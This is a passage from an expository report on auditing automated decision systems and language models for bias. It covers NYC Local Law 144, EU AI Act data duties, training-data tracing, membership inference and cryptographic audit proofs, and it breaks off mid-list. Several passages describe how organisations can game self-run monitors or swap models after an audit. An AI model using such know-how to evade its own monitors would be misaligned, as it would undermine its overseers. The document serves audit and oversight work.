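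With continuous auditing, the auditor does not have to decide whether a changed system counts as a new one. The auditor monitors a property, such as the gap between two groups, regardless of which version makes the decisions. This also covers changes in the world around a fixed model, which a review triggered by updates would miss. Reporting problems case by case is a poor substitute. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot record gradual deterioration, because it does not count as an event.

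The two approaches can work together. A change plan sets out which updates the manufacturer may make, and continuous monitoring checks their effects in use. But monitoring works only for properties that can be measured in ordinary use, so staged tests would still be needed to check for rare, dangerous failures after an important update.

### Who runs the monitor

The organisation that uses a system usually has to run the continuous monitoring, since it holds the data on decisions, outcomes and people's group membership. It therefore audits itself, and has a reason to choose measures and thresholds that are unlikely to raise an alarm. Even a sound statistical test offers little protection against this, because a company could restart the betting test whenever the stake reached 15, or run several tests and report only the one that raised no alarm.

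A continuous audit can also lose its independence when developers use its results to improve the model. Vadlamani and colleagues would count an audit as a success if its results guide further development and the improved model then passes. But a developer who keeps adjusting a model to satisfy one monitor may fix only what that monitor measures. If the monitor is itself an AI model, as they note, it also has to be audited.

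One reply is to separate running the monitor from designing it. A regulator or outside auditor can fix the measures, the betting rule and the alarm threshold in advance, as the FDA does when it approves the tests in a change plan. Anyone with the decision log can then recalculate the stake and would notice a restart. An outside auditor can also test the monitor, as a financial auditor tests a company's internal controls. The auditor could feed it data with a known shift, check that the alarm goes off, and repeat some measurements from ordinary customers' accounts.

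These safeguards make self-monitoring more credible, but the company still supplies the log. If it leaves out some decisions, the recalculated stake will be wrong.

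## Biased training data and biased test data

A complete and accurate log of decisions can still mislead an auditor if the decisions were biased. Developers often train a model on such records, and auditors then test it on more records from the same source. If both sets have the same bias, auditors cannot detect it by measuring the model's accuracy.

### How bias gets into the data

According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), automated systems can discriminate because their data is unrepresentative, reflects historical bias, or correlates with protected traits such as race or sex.

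Sometimes a whole group is missing from the data. Analysts at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, search for job candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send employers a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022. None of the candidates was 55 or older, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An auditor cannot calculate a selection rate for a group with no members, so comparing only the age groups in the data would have missed the problem. Galdón-Clavell found it by also comparing the data with Spain's official labour force survey.

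Labels may record past decisions instead of what the model is meant to predict. The hiring software company pymetrics asked job applicants to play online games and used the results to recommend or reject them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for each client, the company trained its models using at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. The label "current employee" records whom the employer hired and kept, which is not the same as who would do the job well. If managers used to overlook good candidates from one group, few members of that group would be among the positive examples, though pymetrics did try to remove bias from each model it built.

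In other cases, outcomes are known only for people who were accepted, as with the lender's repayment data in the previous section. Barcelona Activa has even less information, because it keeps no record of the candidates that the platform's search left out and does not systematically follow up the people it shortlists. Its data therefore cannot show whether the search passed over people who would have done well.

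Finally, a feature may be a proxy, meaning that it stands in for a protected trait. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates how far proxies shifted a model's scores on Adult, a standard set of US census records used to predict who has a high income. The records include, for example, whether somebody is a husband or a wife, so they can still reveal a person's sex after the sex column is deleted. On average, proxies raised men's scores by 7.5 points and lowered women's by 8.0. On the COMPAS data, the disadvantaged racial group's rate of favourable outcomes was 27 points lower, but the chosen proxies lowered its scores by only 1.2 points, so they seem to explain little of that gap.

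### A model that passes because the records are wrong

Suppose an employer has records on two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 in each group are qualified for a job. Past assessors judged group A correctly but marked 100 of group B's 500 qualified people as unqualified. A new model learns to reproduce the records perfectly, so it accepts 500 people from group A and 400 from group B. The table compares what an auditor would find using the records with what they would find if they knew who was actually qualified.

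| Measure | Using the records (A / B) | Using the truth (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 100% / 100% | 100% / 90% |
| Qualified people accepted | 100% / 100% | 100% / 80% |
| Unqualified people accepted | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Accepted people who are qualified | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% / 40% | 50% / 40% |

The model rejects 20% of group B's qualified people, yet it scores perfectly on every measure that relies on the labels. Only the acceptance rates, which don't depend on the labels, differ between the groups. They are 50% for group A and 40% for group B, a demographic parity gap of 10 percentage points. An auditor could easily overlook even this gap, because 40% is exactly four fifths of 50%, so the model just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Following up the people the employer accepts would not reveal the problem either, because all 400 from group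 B are qualified.

Biased test data can also make a better model look worse. A model that accepted all 500 qualified people in group B would appear to make 100 mistakes, so its measured accuracy for that group would be 90%. It would also seem to accept 17% of the unqualified people (100 of 600), compared with none in group A. An auditor who trusted the records would recommend the model that rejects qualified people.

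The parity gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the records are wrong. If only 400 people in group B really were qualified, perhaps because fewer of them could afford the necessary training, the records, the model and every figure in the table's first column would be the same. No statistic calculated from those records can therefore distinguish the two situations.

The auditor therefore needs new evidence, for example from reassessing some of the people the model rejected. If the records are wrong in the way described, one in six of group B's 600 rejected people is qualified. A random sample of 17 would then include at least one qualified person about 95% of the time (1 − (5/6)¹⁷). If the records are right, a careful reassessment would find none. The auditor should also reassess some rejected people from group A, to check whether the mistakes affect only group B. The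 new assessors must not share the old ones' bias.

In the dispute over COMPAS, both sides judged the tool by criminal records, which include only offences known to the authorities. If the police watched one group more closely than another, neither side's measure would reveal it.

### Auditing without data on race or sex

To calculate any of these gaps, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, but often nobody has recorded it. In the pymetrics data, race is missing for 60% of applicants and gender for 52%, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. In Barcelona, 24% of the records lack gender.

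One remedy is to infer the missing trait from a proxy. A common method in the United States estimates a person's race from their surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. The audit then inherits the proxy's errors. If those errors are unrelated to the model's decisions within each group, they shrink the gap:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of people labelled as group A who belong to group B, and b is the share of people labelled as group B who belong to group A. The bank in the earlier example had a true gap of 15 points. If 20% of the people under each label belong to the other group, the auditor measures only 15 × 0.6 = 9 points.

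Errors that are related to the decisions can exaggerate the gap instead. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one district and 40% from another, regardless of race. Two racial groups of equal size apply, with 80% of one group living in the first district and 80% of the other in the second. The true approval rates are 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points, but an auditor who infers race from district will report a gap of 20 points. To tell whether the proxy exaggerates or understates the gap, the auditor needs to know the race of some applicants, and those who volunteer it may differ from the rest.

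Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, propose calculating how much difference the missing people could make. For any one group, they suppose that all the people with missing data belong to it:

lowest selection rate = known selected / (known applicants + missing applicants)

highest selection rate = (known selected + missing applicants) / (known applicants + missing applicants)

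If an employer's hiring tool selected 50 of 100 known Black applicants and another 100 applicants did not state their race, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 25% or as high as 75%. These are extreme cases, because the applicants who did not state their race are unlikely to all belong to one group. An auditor can narrow the range by checking how many of them the tool selected. If it selected 50 of those 100, the rate must lie between 33% and 67%.

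### Local Law 144 in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the largest public collection of legally required bias audits, and most of them have this problem. Since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) sets out what the auditor must calculate. For every sex, every racial or ethnic category and every combination of them, the auditor reports the share of applicants whom the tool selects, and divides it:

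impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Neither calculation requires labels, so wrong labels cannot hide a gap from the auditor. But the figures also don't show whether the applicants were qualified. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

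Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that the audits measure only one type of bias, and only for race and gender. Such an audit would not have checked for Barcelona's missing older candidates. Cen and Alur add that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticise the use of the median because two groups can be equal at the median and very unequal elsewhere. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are from group A, the selection rates are 18% and 2%, and the ratio is 0.11.

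#### What reviews of compliance found

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the law's first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who says recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors does not need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law.

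In the 13 audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because the published audits may be the favourable ones. An employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply and publish nothing.

Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

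Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has since gained staff, money and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its early priorities.

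#### Exclusions and pooled data

An audit can follow the rules and still leave people of unknown race or sex out of its ratios, although the summary must state how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues found such people in 83% of audits, and in several they far outnumbered the people with complete data. When the researchers applied their formula for missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that people with missing data were distributed like the others, the figure was 28%.

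An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This often excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Caution about small samples is reasonable, but the rule uses a percentage instead of a number of people. Among 100,000 applicants, a category that makes up 1.9% has 1,900 members, which is more than the 1,570 per group that an auditor needs to detect a 5-point gap.

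The rules let auditors pool data from different jobs and employers, which can hide opposite biases. If a tool selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B for finance jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs, then with equal numbers of applicants the pooled rates are both 50%. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, said the study found roughly this pattern (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

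Across about 4 million applications, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately and found that 17.6% of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. Correcting for the large number of tests lowered this figure to 10.6%. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with such a disparity. Dunham reports that roughly 40,000 more applications would have gone forward if the models had treated the affected groups like the most favoured one. The models produced these results without explicit information about race, since the applicants had only played games.

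In Barcelona's data, too, men and women had statistically indistinguishable results overall, but the impact ratio for women was 0.79 for shortlists in the middle salary range and 0.77 in the 46 to 55 age group. Galdón-Clavell had no data on candidates' skills or experience, and TalentClue did not disclose how its search ranks people. The audit could therefore show where the disparities were, but not whether they came from the platform, the analysts' choices or differences between the candidates.

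Auditors who have too little real data may use synthetic test data, as in about 16% of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats real people. Some test data had identical selection rates for every group.

### The AI Act's rules on data

Local Law 144 requires auditors to measure results, while the European AI Act also regulates the data behind them. Under Article 10 of the 2024 text, which predates this year's amendments, the data that providers of high-risk systems use for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps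 to correct them.

These duties would help with some kinds of bias more than others. A provider that compared its data with official population figures, as Galdón-Clavell did, would notice a missing age group. In the example of the two groups of 1,000, the records cover everyone and have no blanks. The provider would find the parity gap, but it could discover the 100 wrong labels only by reassessing people, and "as far as possible" does not specify how much reassessment is enough.

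Looking for bias may require sensitive data, which European privacy law generally forbids organisations to process without a specific justification. The restricted categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not work. The provider must limit access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends.

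The provider also must not pass the data to other parties. This protects applicants, but it could obstruct an outside auditor, who might have to ask the provider to run the calculations. Even under the exception, if applicants have never stated their ethnicity, the provider has to ask them or infer it.

### Auditing the outputs of language models

Large language models learn from so much text that no one can relabel it by hand, so researchers usually measure bias in the outputs. One common method is to change a name in the input and keep everything else the same. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) used this method in what they describe as the largest bias audit so far, with 1.9 billion data points, reported in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*.

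The researchers tested 16 models on the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 tasks, such as judging whether a government is credible. Each sentence contained enough evidence to determine the answer. One described a government that could not support its funding claims when its partners asked for proof. The right answer is "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. The researchers translated the material into Russian and Chinese and asked every question in four ways.

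For each sentence and name, they calculated a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, with positive weights for favourable answers and negative weights for unfavourable ones. They then compared it with the scores for all the other names in the same sentence:

bias = (score for this name − average score for all names) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose "credible" counts as +1 and "not credible" as −1, and the model gives Sweden a 10% chance of being credible. Sweden's score is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. If the average is −0.86 and the standard deviation is 0.04, Sweden's bias is +1.5. Averaging over many sentences shows whether the model consistently favours a name. But a large value does not always mean a large practical effect. Here, the model would still classify Sweden as "not credible".

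The models favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, and Western and richer countries over the Global South. They also favoured Western companies and treated defence and pharmaceutical companies less favourably. Asking in Russian or Chinese did not remove the preference for the West. To check that invented sentences were a fair test, the researchers repeated the measurement with real texts, such as news articles and social media posts. For Llama 3 70B, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.98.

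Other audits search for bias in everyday decisions. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 invent 20 characters for each racial group, gender identity or political ideology, and then choose between two actions on behalf of each character. They collected 506 situations in which the choices differed significantly between groups. In 20 situations that offered a formal and an informal way to communicate, for example, GPT-5.4 chose the formal one 39.9% of the time for Native American and Pacific Islander characters and 57.4% of the time for White, Black and Asian characters.

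The number 506 does not measure how common such bias is. Alexander and colleagues tried 804 combinations of an activity and a social characteristic, and rewrote a situation up to three times if it showed no significant difference. With up to four attempts per combination at the 5% significance level, chance alone could produce as many as 150 cases. The researchers acknowledge that they were deliberately searching for bias and did not correct for repeated attempts.

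Neither audit identifies where the bias came from. Elbouanani and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, reduced bias even though it does not change the text the model first learned from. Larger models were also more biased than smaller ones, though models of different sizes in one family often learn from much the same text. The strength of a bias therefore depends on how the provider trains the model as well as on the data. In Alexander and colleagues' experiment, a stereotype could have entered either when the model invented the characters or when it chose for them.

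A bias that comes from the training text could have several explanations. A model may be harsh on drug companies because journalists covered their offences more heavily than other companies' offences, or because drug companies committed more of them. The model should not let a company's name outweigh the evidence in a sentence in either case, but the remedies differ. A provider could test an explanation by removing the suspected texts, retraining the model and repeating the audit. This is very expensive for a large model, and an outside auditor who cannot see the training data does not know which texts to suspect.

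## Checking training data that the auditor cannot read

An auditor who suspects that a model's training text caused a bias cannot read all of that text, because it is too long and the provider usually keeps it secret. OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 25,000 years to finish them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) found that training data was among the subjects on which developers disclosed least.

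Training data would be hard to audit even if developers disclosed it, because there is so much of it. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) remarked that even if OpenAI or Google shared its training data, it would be unclear where to start. Researchers have since built tools to examine the corpora (collections of text) that some developers publish.

### Documentation

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, proposed that the creators of a dataset write a datasheet answering standard questions, such as why they collected the data, what it contains and how they cleaned it. A provenance record lists each item's source, date, licence and later changes. An auditor could learn from a datasheet that a hiring dataset uses current employees as its only positive examples, and could use provenance records to trace a batch of wrong labels to one supplier. But Elazar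 and colleagues note that the builders of large web corpora typically describe how they built a corpus, not what it contains.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for these summaries. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the template covers the types of data, their sources, and how the provider handled copyright and illegal content. Much of the information is coarse. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset built from the published summaries, records size bands, a cut-off date and yes-or-no answers for each kind of source.

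By the time enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 more were missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab has now found 80, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* still reports vague and incomplete answers. An auditor can learn from such a summary that a provider used web pages, but not how those pages portray a particular group.

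### Searching and counting

An auditor who has the corpus can use software to analyse it. Elazar and colleagues built two tools, one that counts features across a whole corpus and one that finds every document containing a phrase. They applied them to ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. About half the documents in RedPajama, a corpus made to reproduce the training data of Meta's first Llama models, were duplicates. They also found personal information, toxic language and questions from tests used to evaluate models.

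To search quickly, the program first lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All the occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the list. A list of 4.6 trillion positions takes only about 42 halvings. The sorted list can take several times as much storage as the corpus, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed theirs to 44% of the corpus's size. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one large machine.

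Xu and colleagues used the index to look for leaked test questions. They cut each question or passage into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in the corpus. In recent web crawls, up to 40% of the entries in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, were contaminated. A model trained on those pages may remember answers instead of working them out. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the C4 corpus contained anything from under 2% to over 50% of a test's inputs, depending on the test. An auditor who reuses a published audit set therefore has reason to search for leaked copies first.

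Counting can also reveal bias. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. A classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, and in 0.0009% of a corpus restricted to educational text. They also tested 16 filters that developers use to remove low-quality or toxic text, and most were more likely to keep the English associated with White Americans than African American Language. A provider that discovered this bias before training could change the filter.

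The count depended on the classifier's accuracy. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts that the classifier had rated 50% to 60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The true shares may therefore be even lower, unless the classifier also missed many examples.

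The content of a corpus also does not reliably predict a model's bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares models trained on different open corpora, using a test that counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. A model with no preference would score 50%. Across seven corpora, the scores ranged from 56.2% to 59.2%, each with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Removing the Reddit text from one corpus changed the score from 56.2% to 56.3%. The test is coarse, but on this evidence an auditor who had read all seven corpora could not have predicted which model would be the most biased.

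### From an output back to the text

An auditor may also start from a suspicious answer and look for its source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo models in about 4.5 seconds:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, meaning long stretches with uncommon words.
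3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their wording fits the whole conversation.

The tool traced a statement about Seattle's Space Needle to web pages that a user could check, and a line in a Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits. However, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging two overlapping stretches of text can highlight a passage that never occurs whole in the corpus. Renaming the variables in computer code also breaks long matches into short, common ones, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the true source then no longer ranks first.

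A more basic problem is that a matching document need not have caused the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from hundreds of paraphrases and translations, and would have written the sentence without that document. Conversely, a model's negative answers about a country could come from thousands of articles that share no distinctive phrase with them. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating matches as causes.

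Retraining the model without a document would test for a cause, but nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead. In their simplest form they use the slopes by which training adjusts the weights. A training step on a document changes the loss on the answer by approximately:

change in the answer's loss ≈ −η × sum over weights of (document's slope × answer's slope)

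Suppose a model has two weights, the document's slopes are 2 and −1, and the answer's slopes are 1 and −3. Multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding the results gives 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−3) = 5. With a step size η of 0.01, training on the document lowers the answer's loss by 0.05, so the document made the answer more likely. More elaborate versions correct for how the slopes change as the weights move, but in a large model they can only approximate this correction.

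Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested such influence estimates by retraining models. They trained small language models on a full corpus, and others on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or linked the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They then identified what only the full-corpus models had learned and looked at the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential. For grammar, the removed kind of sentence made up 30% to 86% of the best method's top ten, depending on the pattern. For facts, no method exceeded 35%.

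Many of the other sentences were still relevant. With one method, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts in Wikipedia mentioned only half of the fact. These can still matter, since a model may partly guess a capital from how often it has seen the city's name. But an ordinary keyword search did better than every influence method on one grammatical pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken estimates could lead to unwarranted blame or the removal of harmless data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effect of actually changing the data.

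Attribution methods disagree, so a company could choose one that finds no problem with its data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises this risk. An auditor can reduce it by choosing the method before seeing any results. The company could then test the strongest findings by retraining a small model without the suspected texts.

### Membership inference

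None of these tools works when the provider discloses nothing. The auditor can still use a statistical test called membership inference to check whether the model trained on a text they already have. The test relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting its training text.

First, the auditor submits the text and gets the probability that the model gave to each of its tokens. A common score is perplexity:

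perplexity = e^(−average log probability)

If the average log probability is −2, the perplexity is about 7.4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens each time. A low perplexity means the text is familiar to the model. Another score, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of only the least predictable tokens, such as unusual names, which a model not trained on the text would probably fail to predict.

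Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. The auditor therefore scores similar texts that were certainly not in the training data, called non-members, and calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + non-members at least as familiar as the text) / (1 + all non-members)

If two of 99 non-members are at least as familiar as the text, p is 3/100, or 0.03.

This takes more than ordinary black-box access, because the auditor needs the model's probabilities for text they supply. Many APIs return no probabilities, or return them only for the model's own output, so an outside auditor of a commercial model may need the provider's help.

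### Why a list of suspects can be half wrong

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 documents, and the provider trained on 100 of them. The test detects 50% of those 100 and raises a false alarm for 5% of the rest. It flags 50 documents correctly and 45 wrongly (5% of 900), so 45 of the 95 flagged documents are mistakes, even though each has a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the provider had trained on only 10 of the documents, the test would flag about 5 correctly and 50 wrongly.

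The 5% is the share of unused documents that the test wrongly flags. An author or a court wants to know what share of the flagged documents the provider never used. That depends on how many documents the provider used, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

### A framework for documents and collections

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) separates three goals: deciding whether the provider used a particular document, deciding whether it used any document in a collection, and listing the documents in the collection that it is suspected of using.

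To test a single document, the auditor splits it into passages and calculates several familiarity scores for each. A formula fitted on documents known to be in or out of the training data combines these into one score per passage. The auditor compares each passage's score with those of passages from non-members to get a p-value, then combines the p-values into a document score, as in the test for dishonest resellers. One very familiar passage can therefore affect the result even if the rest of a long document shows no sign of familiarity. Finally, the auditor compares the document's score with those of a separate set of non-members to get a p-value for the whole document.

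To check whether a collection of documents was in the training data, an auditor can use a permutation test to compare the documents' scores with those of documents that were not in it. Weak signals from many documents can then add up to a clear result.

For the list, the auditor uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of wrong names. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

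p-value in position r ≤ (r / number of documents) × permitted share of wrong names

The auditor lists every document up to that position. With five documents and a permitted share of 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.70, the first three documents go on the list. The procedure is much stricter than a 5% test when most documents are innocent. To list 50 of 1,000 documents at the same 10% share, the auditor needs p-values of 0.005 or less for all 50.

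Niu and colleagues prove that these error limits hold if unused documents in the collection are statistically interchangeable with the non-members. They tested the framework on research papers from a model's original training data, and on synthetic web text and medical questions that they used for fine-tuning. The last two columns of the table are for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of which were in the training data.

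| Documents | Used documents detected, at 5% false alarms | Collections detected | Used documents listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 23% | About 75% to 100% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic text | 39% | 97% to 100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions | 82% | 100% | About 75% |

Detecting that a provider used a collection is much easier than identifying which documents it used. Even when every research paper in the collection had been in training, the list contained only 11% to 13% of them. The collection test can also miss light use. When a tenth of the synthetic texts had been in training, it detected this 9% to 26% of the time. Repetition probably explains part of the difference between the rows, because the fine-tuned models trained on the synthetic text ten times and on the medical questions twice.

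Wrong names made up less than 10% of the list on average in these tests. But in a further test on the medical data, the researchers chose non-members with too many long answers, and their share of the list rose above 10% when few of the documents had been in training.

### Tests that detect the date or the style

The main objection to membership inference is that a test may detect a difference in date, subject or style between the suspected texts and the non-members, and report it as membership. Long answers are a mild case of this problem. Researchers often used old Wikipedia articles as members and articles written after the model's release as non-members. A classifier can separate those by date and topic without querying the model. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences of this kind in most of the recent test sets it examined.

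Niu and colleagues' fourth case study, on 165 books, has the same weakness. It treats books published by 2021 as members and books from 2023 as non-members, so a good result could partly reflect the books' age. The other three case studies compare documents with held-out documents from the same source.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, measured how much the choice of comparison texts affects tests of whether a text was in the training data. The study used open corpora to count exactly how often each sentence occurred in training. For famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, a perplexity test had an AUC of 0.83 when the non-members were the same kind of line with a word changed. With the same model and famous lines, the AUC rose to 0.94 when the non-members were newly written prose.

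For ordinary sentences from novels, the AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, so more copies did not make a sentence easier to detect. Comparing each sentence with a version in which one word had been changed was also an imperfect test. The model usually scored the author's original word higher than the replacement, but the gap was about the same whether the sentence had occurred once or a hundred times, so it probably reflected good word choice rather than memory.

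Later designs try to make the two sets of texts alike. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of an open model saved partway through training. Texts already used in training are members, and texts scheduled for later training are non-members. Both come from the same distribution, so a difference in familiarity is good evidence of training.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead matches members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, and excludes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data. A classifier given only the texts did no better than chance (AUC 0.50), so the matching worked. On the matched data, the best of 18 membership tests reached an AUC of only 0.68. Without matching, the AUCs of some tests rose or fell by as much as 0.42.

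Detection was far better for some data. The more effective tests averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Membership inference may therefore be good enough to show that a provider trained on certain test questions, even though it is poor at recognising ordinary web pages.

These designs show how well a test works on open models, but an auditor of a closed model still has to find suitable non-members. A publisher might have edited but unreleased articles from the same years. A provider could supply texts that it held back from training, but the auditor would have to trust the provider that they were held back.

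### What membership tests add to a bias audit

Membership inference can support an explanation of a bias that the auditor has already measured. Suppose a model treats one ethnic group harshly, and the auditor suspects that an archive of forum posts is the cause. A collection test with well-matched non-members could show that the provider probably trained on the archive, but not that the archive caused the bias, because the model may have learned the bias from other data. The auditor would still need influence estimates or, better, a model retrained without the archive, and both require the provider's cooperation.

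An auditor can also use the test to check whether the audit set was in the training data. If it was, the model may have learned balanced answers to those questions only, and the auditor can write new questions.

A membership test is much less useful for finding out what a corpus lacks. Official population figures revealed Barcelona's missing older candidates, but a membership test examines only the texts that the auditor submits, so it cannot measure a group's share of the corpus. A negative result is weak evidence that a text was absent, since the tests miss most documents that a model saw only a few times. The test also cannot show whether a label is correct, because it may detect a record whether or not the past assessor judged the person fairly.

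## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of audit results

Auditors who run membership tests often have to trust the provider's claims, for example that it held certain texts back from training. Auditors who query a model cannot tell whether the same model serves customers. Cryptographic proofs and special hardware can reduce this reliance on trust by letting auditors verify a property of a model that is kept secret, and letting customers verify that they are using the model that passed the audit.

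*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. The insurer does not want competitors to see the model, while the auditor wants evidence that the model decides at least 95% of claims correctly.

### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

The insurer first publishes a commitment, a value that binds it to one model without revealing the model. A simple commitment uses a hash, the short fingerprint that software auditors also use:

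commitment = hash(model's weights, random number)

Changing a single weight would change the hash, so the insurer cannot later pass off another model as the one it committed to. The random number hashed with the weights stops a competitor from checking a guess about the weights by hashing that guess.

A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a statement about the committed model is true and reveals nothing else. In most of the published schemes, the audit works roughly as follows:

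1. The insurer commits to its model and, if the audit concerns training, to its training data.
2. The auditor supplies test claims together with the right decisions.
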